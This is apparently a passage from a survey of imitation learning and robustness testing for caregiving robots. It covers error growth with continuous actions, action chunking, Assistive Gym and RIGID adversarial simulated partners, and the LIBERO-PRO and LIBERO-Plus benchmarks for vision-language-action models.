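Counting movements as right or wrong suits a choice between two buttons better than the movement of a spoon, which is a set of continuous numbers that a network almost never reproduces exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can make its average error arbitrarily small and still fail to match the expert exactly. By the classical count, such a policy errs at every step, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is 40,000. A useful theory for robots has to measure how large the errors are and whether they grow.

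The simplest case has one dimension. Let $x_t$ be the spoon's sideways distance from its intended path, and suppose that each step multiplies it by a fixed number $a$, so that $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$. With $a = 0.9$, an error of 1 cm has all but vanished after 50 steps, or five seconds. With $a = 1.05$ it has grown to about 11.5 cm, and the spoon is nowhere near the mouth. A real policy also makes new errors as it goes, and these add up too:

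| Multiplier per step | One 1 cm error, after 50 steps | A new 1 mm error at every step, after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 mm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 1.05 | 11.5 cm | 21 cm |

The multiplier $a$ depends partly on the policy. Suppose that the arm stays still unless it receives a command, and that the policy responds to an offset $x$ with a movement $kx$. Then $a = 1 + k$. A policy with $k = -0.1$ corrects a tenth of the error at each step, while one with $k = 0.05$ moves the spoon slightly further from the path. If the operators never strayed from the path, both $x$ and the sideways movement were zero in every recording. Both policies fit those recordings perfectly, so nobody could tell from the data which one training had produced.

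### Two systems with identical demonstrations

An obvious hope is that this problem disappears if the robot and its surroundings are naturally forgiving. Simchowitz and colleagues make a strong assumption of that kind. Take two runs of the same system, starting from states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receiving commands $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The system is stable in their sense if

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

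for some constant $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In words, the effect of any past difference fades exponentially. They require this of the system by itself, which engineers call open-loop stability, and of the system with the expert at the controls. Neither condition covers the system with the imitator at the controls, and their proof exploits that gap.

The proof uses two systems. With one choice of the free parameter (0.4), they are

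$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.4\,p + 0.6\,q + u_p,\qquad q' = -0.6\,p + 0.2\,q + u_q$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.9\,p + 0.6\,q + u_p,\qquad q' = 0.2\,q + u_q$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are two components of the error, $u_p$ and $u_q$ are the commands, and a prime marks the value at the next step. Without commands, errors die out in both systems. In System 1, $p$ would grow by 40 per cent a step on its own, but its coupling with $q$ restrains it.

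Each system has its own expert, and both experts respond to $q$ with the command $u_p = -0.6\,q$. In the demonstrations that matter, $p$ is zero throughout and $q$ shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step on both systems. The recordings are identical, so the learner can't tell which system it will have to control.

The imitator copies the response to $q$. It also has to do something about $p$, which it never saw, so let its response be $u_p = a\,p - 0.6\,q$. Substituting this into the equations gives

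$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = (1.4 + a)\,p \qquad\qquad \text{System 2:}\quad p' = (a - 0.9)\,p$$

Copying the expert has removed the coupling that kept $p$ from growing. The two multipliers differ by 2.3 whatever the value of $a$, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, gives 1.15 and −1.15, so the error grows by 15 per cent a step in either system. The experts avoid this because each sets $a$ for a known system. The first uses $a = -1.4$, the second uses $a = 0.9$, and each removes $p$ in a single step.

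In the full theorem, the learner must also estimate a curved function from $n$ demonstrations. It can do so only up to a small error $\epsilon_n$, and this makes $p$ slightly different from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for any learning method of a certain kind there is a system in their family on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\{\,1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\}.$$

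The result covers methods that return a smooth policy which acts on the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. $L$ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how fast that rate of change can itself change. The factor $1.05^T$ grows from about 11.5 at 50 steps to 131 at 100 and 17,000 at 200, unless the second term caps it earlier. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce $\epsilon_n$ but not the factor. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without new trials, doesn't help either, because the proof depends only on the resulting policy.

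The theorem proves that such worst-case systems exist, but not that a feeding arm is one of them. Still, one of the accompanying simulations raises concern about judging a policy by its fit to held-out recordings. On the constructed system, that fit kept improving during training while the policy's actual runs got worse. Random commands came closer to the target than any of the learned policies, because the system tolerates random errors, while the learned policies amplified their own.

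A separate theorem assumes only that the expert can stabilise the system, which need not be stable by itself. The factor then becomes $2^T$, again up to a cap, and no policy can avoid this, even one with a memory or an elaborate use of randomness. An error that doubles at every step grows from a micrometre to a metre in 20 steps. The proof applies only to systems with many variables (at least 37 for a task of 50 steps).

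Caregiving probably includes both kinds of system. If the policy stops sending commands, a spoon on a position-controlled arm stays where it is, but a person who can't control their trunk and is half lifted from a bed topples. The weaker guarantees therefore apply to lifting, where a failure is likely to do the most harm.

### Moving without looking

One way to avoid the error growth in the first theorem is to use action chunks, in which the robot carries out several movements before the policy receives a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to the error and so can't amplify it, while the system's own stability shrinks it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy's response to each new observation multiplies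 an error by at most 3, and that the system's stability multiplies it by 0.9 per step. A chunk of $\ell$ steps then multiplies the error by at most $3 \times 0.9^{\ell}$, which drops below 1 when the chunk has 11 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants, so moderate chunks can be enough.

The guarantee holds only if the system is stable by itself, the policy's actions don't change arbitrarily sharply with its input, and the policy is stable in whatever model of the system its chunks imply. The robot also has to carry out enough of each chunk before looking again; one step out of ten is not enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low-level controller that drives the robot's hand to commanded positions provides the stability. In a simulated task with an assembly robot, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. With HalfCheetah, a simulated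 running robot that lacks this stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

Committing to actions in chunks has no benefit under the older way of counting errors. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that a policy that commits to ten steps at a time makes a tenth as many decisions, but each decision can go wrong in up to ten times as many ways. Chunking shows an advantage only when the theory accounts for how errors fade.

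*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether small errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many moments, Goyal altered one command by about the policy's typical error and compared the result with an undisturbed run for up to 24 steps. At most of these moments, the result was unclear. Where it was clear, errors grew more often than they shrank. In three of the tasks, the median rate of growth would make an error 24 to 50 per cent larger after 24 steps. Giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage.

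These measurements are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' assumption. This may be because a tracking controller returns the hand to its commanded position but doesn't return an object that the hand has knocked aside. Goyal also notes that errors need not propagate at the same rate during free movement and contact. In caregiving, the chunking guarantee may hold while the hand moves toward the mouth, but it is safest not to assume that it still holds at the lips.

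Chunks do help in practice, though, and part of the reason may have little to do with stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunks with policies that decide at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, the delayed policies did as well or better. The operators' movements were easiest to predict from camera images recorded ten steps earlier, which suggests that the operators' behaviour includes a delay. In other tasks chunks had a further advantage, because a chunked policy learns to act on observations of many ages and so behaves like several policies combined.

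### Randomness and more varied demonstrations

The first theorem doesn't cover diffusion policies, because their randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate how this might help with a one-dimensional system that multiplies the error by either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$ at each step, where the learner doesn't know the sign. If $\rho = 1.05$ and the current error is $x$, a policy can add either $1.05x$ or $-1.05x$ with equal probability. Half the time this cancels the error exactly, and otherwise it makes the error 2.1 times as large. After three steps, a 1 cm error has a seven in eight chance of being gone and a one in eight chance of having grown to 9.3 cm.

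That trade-off is good if the aim is a low average cost with a cap on the worst outcome, but bad if the robot is working next to somebody's eye. An engineer could instead give the policy a memory, since in this example the result of one movement reveals the sign and the next movement can remove the error.

The case for diffusion policies is also more experimental than theoretical. On the constructed system, they did better than plain imitation, and adding action chunks helped further. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a broad class of randomized policies still does badly in the worst case, either because errors grow exponentially or because extra data reduce them too slowly. Lazzati and colleagues report that trained diffusion policies rarely produce several distinct actions for the same situation, and that theirs did not. If so, something other than random choice between actions explains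 the success of diffusion policies.

The most general remedy is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's own runs are spread widely enough around the path, plain imitation works, and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues produce such data by having a computer add small random disturbances to the operator's commands in some demonstrations. The robot carries out the disturbed commands, but the computer records the ones the operator intended. The operator has to keep correcting for the disturbances, so the recordings include those corrections. In the one-dimensional example, the corrections determine whether $k$ should be −0.1 or 0.05.

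With half of the demonstrations disturbed and half clean, their bound on the error in a run is proportional to

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{error on the mixed demonstrations}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbances. The expert must keep the system stable, the system and the policies must respond smoothly, and $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The system doesn't have to be stable by itself, so the recipe reaches cases where chunks fail. In simulated running tasks it did about as well as DAgger, although the team collected all the data in one go and never let an unfinished policy take control. Recording the disturbed commands as though the operator had meant them ruined the result.

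This method suits care much better than DAgger because a human stays in charge throughout, but it is difficult to use near contact. Less than a millimetre of compression takes the force on the face to its limit, so disturbances near the skin would have to be a small fraction of a millimetre, and the recordings would cover corrections only within that narrow range. The force also changes abruptly when the spoon first touches a tooth, so the smoothness condition fails at the moment of most interest. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Larger disturbances are reasonable while the spoon is well away from the face, or with a mannequin.

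### A person is not a fixed system

All the theorems about continuous movement assume that one fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the command, and that this rule is the same during the demonstrations and afterwards. A person's behavior is hard to describe with such a rule. If a spoon hits someone's teeth on Monday, she may pull back from it on Tuesday even though the robot is doing nothing different. Her reaction also depends on things the robot can't sense, such as pain or whether she has finished swallowing. If the demonstrations used a manikin, the rule changes as soon as the robot works with a person.

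The lower bounds still hold for a changing system, because fixed systems are a special case of changing ones, so allowing change can't make the worst case easier. The guarantees for chunks and for varied demonstrations would need a new proof to carry over.

A person can also make a policy look better than it is. If the diner moves her head to close a tenth of the gap at each step, a policy that would otherwise multiply the spoon's error by 1.05 per step multiplies it by about 0.95 instead, and a 1 cm error shrinks to less than a millimetre after 50 steps. If the same policy fed a woman with a weak neck and a headrest behind her, the error would grow to 11.5 cm. A policy could therefore pass a trial with healthy volunteers, who lean towards the spoon without thinking, and still be unstable for the people who need it. Researchers can test for this effect in simulation by altering the simulated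 person's body.

The theory also mostly concerns expected cost, and it caps the cost of a bad run so that the average stays meaningful. Protecting a patient requires a limit on the worst contact, which is closer to what barrier-function guarantees are designed to provide.

The theory and the needs of care conflict most directly over chunk length. In the invented example above, the guarantee required chunks of 11 steps. At ten steps a second, the robot would move for 1.1 seconds without using new observations. The spoon would travel 11 cm in that time at 10 cm per second, the speed limit worked out earlier for a person who can't pull their head back. Cutting the chunk to four steps reduces this distance to 4 cm, but an error then roughly doubles with each chunk, since $3 \times 0.9^4$ is about 2.

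A robot could vary the chunk length, using long chunks in free space and short ones near the mouth. Goyal found that a network can predict from camera images and joint readings whether an error will grow during a chunk, so the robot might be able to choose the length itself. But a shorter chunk reduces the error only if the policy corrects it after the next observation, and in Goyal's tests that seldom happened.

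A separate fast controller, like the one that keeps Sun and colleagues' dressing robot in line with the person's arm, is more promising. If that controller is stable, it could serve as the low-level controller in Zhang and colleagues' argument, and the learned policy would supply only a slow plan relative to the person's body. Their theorem doesn't cover a controller that follows a moving person, so for now only experiments support the idea.

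## Simulation tests: changing the person and changing the scene

In a simulator, researchers can pair a policy with a person who helps, stays limp or gets in the way, and can repeat the same meal thousands of times without hurting anyone. This lets them test the theoretical concern that a policy may work only because the person corrects its errors. They can also leave the person out and change the room to test how much a camera-based policy depends on the scenes in its training data.

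### A simulated robot and a simulated person

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a free simulator in which a robot helps a person with six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm, drinking, eating, pulling on the sleeve of a hospital gown, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed. It includes models of four commercial robots. Other researchers have since used it to study unfamiliar partners and to test monitors that stop a failing policy.

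The simulated person has a male or female body of median size with 40 movable joints. At the start of each run, the simulator picks one of three limitations. A tremor swings the head or arm back and forth by up to 20 degrees, weakness cuts the joints' strength to as little as a quarter, and stiffness cuts their range to as little as half. A separate network, trained on recordings of human movement, checks whether each arm position is anatomically possible. If it isn't, the simulator puts the arm back where it was a moment earlier. This keeps the poses realistic, but the simulator can't represent a shoulder forced past its limit, an injury that a dressing robot might cause.

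The reward has one part for progress on the task and another for the person's preferences:

$$r_H = -\sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i\, C_i$$

Each $C_i$ measures something the person would dislike, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if that term matters for the task and 0 otherwise. The terms include fast movement, spilled food, food entering the mouth too fast, and force above 10 newtons near the target. Spills have a weight of 1, force above 10 newtons near the target has a weight of 0.05, and force elsewhere on the body has a weight of 0.01. These weights are hard to compare because the units differ. Force lowers the total but has no upper limit, so a policy can earn a higher total by pressing harder if that gets enough extra food into the mouth.

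For each combination of robot and task, Erickson and colleagues trained small networks by reinforcement learning over 50,000 runs of 20 seconds, or more than eleven days of simulated time. The simulator gives the policy the exact positions of the person's joints, so the policy does not have to locate the mouth in a camera image.

In the first experiments, the simulated person kept still. In the second, Erickson and colleagues trained two networks at once, one for the robot and one for the person, to increase the same reward. The robot's network received the positions of both bodies and the forces at the robot's hand, while the person's network received the person's joint angles. The simulated person had just enough strength to lift an arm or the head against gravity. The table gives the success rate of the robot that earned the highest reward at each task.

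| Task | Person keeps still | Person trained to help |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Washing an arm | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Lifting an arm onto the bed | 8% | not tested |

They left the last task out of the second experiment because an active person could often lift the arm unaided.

The average gain across the other five tasks was 30 percentage points. The gain was largest in washing and dressing, where the arm's position matters most. In one run, the simulated person turned an arm over so the robot could reach an itch underneath. These results don't show how a robot trained with a helpful partner would do with someone who can't move, because Erickson and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of partner and did not test it with the other. The risk is that the robot and its partner develop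 a routine that works only between the two of them.

### Real people in the simulator

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) tested the policies trained with motionless partners by having real people control the simulated partner. Eight able-bodied volunteers aged 19 to 24 used a virtual-reality headset and two handheld controllers to move the partner's head, waist and arms. They sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed while a virtual robot tried to help them.

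The policies for the Jaco, an arm that mounts on a wheelchair, succeeded in 46 per cent of runs across four tasks with simulated people and 16 per cent with the volunteers. The average for the PR2, a larger mobile robot, rose from 46 to 50 per cent, but with the volunteers it succeeded in every feeding run and none of the washing runs. In some failures, the Jaco moved behind the wheelchair when it should have been scratching an arm, and the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash.

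Erickson and colleagues traced much of the trouble to posture. All simulated men had the same torso height, as did all simulated women, and none of them bent at the waist. The team then varied torso height over a range of 20 cm and waist angles by up to 10 degrees either way, and retrained the policies. With the volunteers, the retrained Jaco policies succeeded in 37 per cent of trials and the PR2 policies in 55 per cent, though both robots still failed every washing trial. The volunteers now tended to agree that the robots had helped them, whereas they had tended to disagree before.

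The old and new policies had scored about the same with simulated people, so nobody could have chosen the better set from those results, even though the difference was obvious to the first people who tried them. The missing variation was ordinary, since healthy students differ in height and lean forward a little. A wheelchair user's slump to one side may differ from the simulated person's posture by much more than 10 degrees.

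The scores leave out much of what matters in care. A feeding run succeeds if at least 75 per cent of the food reaches the mouth, and a washing run succeeds if the robot wipes at least 30 per cent of the markers on the arm, but neither criterion limits force. Virtual reality tests can't show how people react to force either, because the virtual robot doesn't press on the volunteers, so they have no reason to flinch or stiffen.

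### Learning what kind of partner this is

Varying the partner's body is fairly easy, but varying how the partner behaves is harder. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents PALM, a method that trains a robot with many simulated people and has it work out from their movements what sort of person it is helping.

In their version of the scratching task, the robot doesn't know where the itch is or how much the person tends to move. A network called an encoder takes the last four time steps and condenses them into four numbers, $z$, which serve as a short description of the partner. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the partner's next movement from $z$ alone. Training minimises

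$$\|\hat{a}(z) - a_{t+1}\|^2 + c\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\hat{a}(z)$ is the predicted movement and $a_{t+1}$ the actual one. The KL term, with weight $c$, keeps the descriptions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which encourages similar partners to get similar descriptions. The policy then receives $z$ along with its usual sensor readings.

Some earlier methods predict rewards instead of movements, but there is no reward signal in someone's home. A robot that predicts movements can compare its predictions with what the person does there, and use the errors to keep adjusting the encoder.

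To test PALM on unfamiliar partners, He and colleagues divided the simulated person's arms into four regions, trained the robot with itches in three, and tested it on the fourth. The baselines included a plain recurrent network, which has a memory of recent steps but no explicit description of the partner. The scores below are normalised rewards, where higher is better.

| Training partners | PALM, familiar | PALM, unfamiliar | Plain network, familiar | Plain network, unfamiliar |
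|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arms | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, partners more or less active | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with unfamiliar partners in every row. But making the training partners more varied made the task harder. PALM's score with familiar partners fell by more than half, and its score with unfamiliar ones did not improve. Small networks and short training may explain this, but the result is a reason not to assume that training with more simulated people will prepare a robot for everybody.

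He and colleagues also warn that PALM works best with people similar to those in training, and would probably fail with a partner who acted against it, because it "lacks a fall-back safety policy". They measured average performance, which gives little information about the rare partner whose movement sets off a dangerous response.

### A simulated person trained to make the robot fail

One way to find that partner is to train a simulated person to make the robot fail. Without restrictions, the simulated person can defeat almost any policy by thrashing about, and an engineer learns little from that. The useful failures are those that a person could cause by moving normally.

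He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, built a method called RIGID to search for them. It starts with a finished robot policy $\pi_R$ and the simulated person $\pi_H$ that the robot learned to help. It then trains a new person, $\pi'$, to maximise

$$-R(\pi_R, \pi') \;-\; \lambda\, D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_H).$$

$R$ is the reward that robot and person earn together, so the first term favours a person who makes the robot do badly. $D$ measures how far the new person's movements depart from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. At $\lambda = 0$ the new person acts purely to sabotage the robot, while at a very large $\lambda$ they move almost exactly like the original person, with whom the robot works well.

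No simple formula can measure how natural a movement is, so He and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two kinds of examples apart. The examples came from 40 recorded runs with the original person, about ten minutes in total, and from the person trained to cause failures. Training alternated between the discriminator, which got better at recognizing the failure-causing person, and the network controlling that person, which got better at causing failures inconspicuously.

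No single value of $\lambda$ is right, because nobody knows how strange a care recipient's movements might be. RIGID therefore tries many values, from 0.00001 to 10, and adds more wherever naturalness jumps between neighbouring values. He et al. plotted each trained saboteur as a point. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, the share of the saboteur's movement that the discriminator accepts as the original person's, and the vertical axis shows the damage to the robot's reward, rescaled from 0 to 1. The outer edge of the points is the natural-adversarial frontier. Each of these curves required 54 separately trained saboteurs.

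The area under that edge measures robustness, and lower is better. For example, a robot that failed completely with every partner up to a naturalness of 0.6 and worked perfectly beyond it would have an area of 0.6. Two robots can have the same area even if only one fails with highly natural movements, so He and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve. Training can also miss worse saboteurs, so the measured area is more likely to be too small than too large.

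They applied this to a simplified scratching task with only two possible itch positions. The robot succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of runs with its training partner. With saboteurs, it failed often at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and in some failures it hit the person's head. Testing the policy only with its training partner would not have revealed these failures.

### Do real people confirm the frontier?

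He and colleagues ran two checks with people. In the first, eight novices used two of the policies in virtual reality, and then an expert from the research team tried to make the robot collide with the body. All of their runs lay below the frontier, meaning that RIGID had found worse cases at the same level of naturalness. The expert also found the policy with the larger area easier to break. Extending an arm was enough to send the robot into an "unstable rotating behavior".

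That case matters because reaching out is so ordinary. It is also evidence, from a simulated control task, for Tytarenko's claim that neural policies become unstable in unfamiliar situations.

In the second check, 15 people watched pairs of movements, one from a volunteer and one from RIGID with a similar naturalness score, and rated which was closer to the original simulated person. They saw little difference, as expected if the score measures naturalness. Smaller groups of five compared further pairs, and their ratings of danger and naturalness also followed the scores. These checks make the frontier believable as a description of these policies, but the evidence that it predicts how a robot will perform in use comes from only two policies and one expert.

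### Robustness and ordinary performance

He and colleagues also used RIGID to compare four ways of training the robot. Ordinary reinforcement learning used one simulated partner. Population training used three, which had learned alongside the robot from different random starts. The third method was PALM. The fourth trained the ordinary policy further, with saboteurs from its own frontier making up 15 per cent of its partners.

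| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary partners |
|---|---|---|
| One partner | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population of three partners | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| One partner, then saboteurs found by RIGID | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Population training made the robot somewhat more robust, but it now failed in about one in six ordinary runs, which could leave a person who needs help every day worse off. PALM performed slightly worse in ordinary runs and was no more robust. He and colleagues write that the existing methods improve the area, but PALM's area is worse than that of ordinary training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PALM, because they trained it on itches anywhere on both arms. The difference of 0.038 may also be due to chance, since two ordinary policies that differed only in their random starting numbers had visibly different frontiers.

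The last row suggests that a robot can become more robust without losing ordinary performance if it trains on the right failures. This training resembles DAgger, except that a search finds the mistakes before the robot works with any patient. But the same method both supplied the policy's training examples and tested it, so a different kind of search, or a real patient, might reveal failures that neither the training nor the test covered.

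The definition of "natural" is a bigger problem for care. Here it means "similar to 40 runs of a simulated person who learned to cooperate". A spasm is natural for someone with a spinal cord injury, but this discriminator would probably mark it as unnatural, and the resulting failure would then count as excusable on the frontier. The discriminator also scores each moment without memory of earlier ones, so an odd sequence of ordinary postures can pass as natural.

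Both problems have a plausible remedy. He and colleagues point out that the reference recordings could come from real people, and ten minutes of movement is little enough to collect from one client. Computing a frontier took 648 processor-core hours, or about ten hours on a 64-core machine. Tailoring a test to one person before the robot enters their home therefore seems feasible, although someone would still have to build a simulated body that moves like that person's.

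### Changing the scene instead

The robots in Assistive Gym receive exact positions, so these experiments can't test how a robot responds to unfamiliar camera images. This matters most for VLAs, and most tests of it use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. In one task, for example, it puts a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Many VLAs succeed in more than 90 per cent of runs.

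Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that those scores mean little because the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. They changed the objects' appearance or positions, the instructions, the goals or the surroundings, and tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. When objects changed places, success fell to zero or close to it in most cases. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 38 per cent of runs on one group of tasks. When the target object was missing, the arm still reached out and closed its gripper on the empty spot where the object usually stood. A feeding robot with the same fault would bring the spoon to where the mouth usually is, even if the woman had slid down in her chair.

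In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. They later expanded the test to 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 4.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
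| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some, such as tilting the camera by a few degrees, but others nearly double its distance from the table. The smaller changes would happen regularly on a wheelchair-mounted robot, whenever somebody knocked the camera or parked the arm in a different position. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7 per cent when it also had a camera on the robot's wrist, and 16.8 per cent without one.

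π0 scored 70 per cent on moved objects in LIBERO-Plus and almost nothing in LIBERO-PRO, and much of the difference comes from what each test changes. The LIBERO-Plus score combines adding irrelevant objects, which had little effect on several models, with displacing the target, which lowered their scores far more. LIBERO-PRO swaps objects, so the familiar movement leads to the wrong object.

More varied training helped much more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its total score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

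### The 2026 models

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average success rate of 85.7 per cent for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for ΔWAM, a "world action model" that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. With a changed starting pose, ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.6 per cent for π0 the year before. It still does less well when cameras are moved or objects are extensively rearranged.

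*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) compares six models on LIBERO-PRO, using swapped positions and changed instructions. π0.5 averaged 11 per cent and the paper's new model averaged 45, so the benchmark is still difficult. π0.5 looks nearly robust on the other test despite its very low score here.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains the contradiction by distinguishing changes that require a different movement from those that don't. The old movement still works with a new tablecloth, but not when the bowl and the plate have swapped places. In most failing runs of that second kind, the robot fluently performs a familiar movement that no longer fits the task. In care, fresh bedding doesn't require a different movement, but a client lying 20 cm lower in the bed does, and a new client very often does too. The lower scores on LIBERO-PRO are therefore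 more relevant for a care robot.

Those scores may exaggerate the problem, though. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark passes instructions to the models and reran it. π0.5 still succeeded only about 26 per cent of the time on average when the requested task changed, compared with about 1 per cent reported in *Video Prediction Policy 2*. The correction may account for much of that gap, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

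Their remedy is to record the same instruction in scenes that require different movements, and to train on matched pairs of these recordings. In simulation, this raised π0.5's average success rate with swapped objects from 36 to 59 per cent. They then tested it on a real arm, using 400 demonstrations in each case. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when all the demonstrations came from one layout, and in 35 of 40 when they came from four layouts in matched pairs.

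This is the most useful result here for anyone collecting care data. Spreading 400 recorded spoonfuls over several head positions may be far more valuable than recording them all with a volunteer sitting upright, and it takes hardly any extra time. However, the arm was handling objects, and their layout, unlike a person's head position, stays fixed while the arm moves.

### When something moves halfway through

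People move while a robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests for this with 20 kinds of disturbance that begin after the robot has started, such as moving an object, blocking the view or delaying the camera images. Across 17 recent policies, the success rate fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 93.3 to 73.8 per cent, and LingBot-VA, the most robust policy, fell from 98.5 to 81.8 per cent.

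Changing where the object has to go is the nearest equivalent to a moving mouth. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of cases when that place changed before the run, but in only 29.2 per cent when it changed during the run. A policy can thus handle a new head position at the start of a meal and still miss when the woman turns to answer someone.

Taking new observations more often did not solve this. The researchers tested five policies under disturbances such as a moved target or a blocked path, varying how much of each action chunk the policies carried out before taking a new observation. Average success was 21.6 per cent with whole chunks, 24.1 per cent with half of each chunk and 19.2 per cent with an eighth. This agrees with Goyal's finding that policies seldom correct their errors after new observations, and it weakens the case for relying on short chunks near the face.

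Pausing worked much better for four of the five policies. When the robot stopped for a while after the disturbance, their success rose by 19 to 28 points, to near their undisturbed scores, perhaps because many of the disturbances passed in the meantime. Pausing reduced the fifth policy's success by 16 points. Pausing is a sensible default when the spoon is still some distance from the face, but a robot holding someone halfway between bed and chair can't wait for long.

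Small amounts of targeted training also had a large effect in some tests. With ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, π0.5 improved from 20 to 96 per cent on new tasks with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8 to 21 per cent after a change in the camera's calibration.

The policies did worst when changes were combined. Five policies that each succeeded in 70 to 99 per cent of runs under certain single changes succeeded in only 9 to 13 per cent when two or three of those changes came together. The test has only eight tasks, so a rate near 12.5 per cent may mean that the policies kept succeeding at one task and failed at the other seven. Fei and colleagues had also found, with one model and thousands of runs, that pairs of changes lowered performance more than their separate effects would predict. Care usually involves several changes at once, such as different lighting, a different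 chair and a different posture when a client is in a new room.

### What a tabletop leaves out

LIBERO tests robots on objects such as a bottle of salad dressing, which, unlike a person, doesn't lean towards the gripper, pull away or choke. Success depends on where the objects end up, so a robot that crushes the bottle on the way to the basket can still succeed. *Is Success All You Need?* makes the related point that a model's movements can get worse under changed conditions even in runs that it completes, and that the success rate doesn't show this.

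Failures are just as hard to interpret, because an arm that stalls in mid-air and an arm that sweeps across the table both count as one failed run. The difference hardly matters on a table, but near a face a stall is an inconvenience and a sweep could injure someone. A feeding robot with ΔWAM's 87.8 per cent success rate would fail about five times in a meal of 40 spoonfuls, and the score doesn't show how many of those failures would hurt the person being fed.

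None of these experiments combines an unfamiliar image with a person who reacts. Assistive Gym simulates a person but bypasses the camera, and LIBERO's camera-based tasks don't include anyone for the robot to assist. At a real meal, low evening sun might shift the robot's estimate of the mouth's position by two centimetres, so that the spoon touches the woman's lip and she clenches her jaw. The policy would then have to handle both an unfamiliar image and unfamiliar behaviour from the woman, each partly caused by the robot's last movement.

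## Experiments inside the network: can a policy's reasons be read?

Counting a policy's failures in simulation doesn't explain them. When an arm closes its gripper where a bottle used to stand, the network may have failed to detect that the bottle was gone, or it may have detected this and sent the arm there anyway. These faults look identical from outside, but better vision might fix the first and more varied demonstrations might fix the second. Researchers have therefore begun to record the activity inside robot policies, work out what it represents, and alter it to see how the robot's movement changes. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses VLAs that handle household objects, so we can only infer how it applies to caregiving robots.

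### Many facts in the same numbers

A VLA processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every patch of the camera image, every word of the instruction and every part of the upcoming movement. In OpenVLA, each list has 4,096 numbers. Almost all are non-zero at every moment, and no single number stands for a fact such as "the gripper is holding the bowl".

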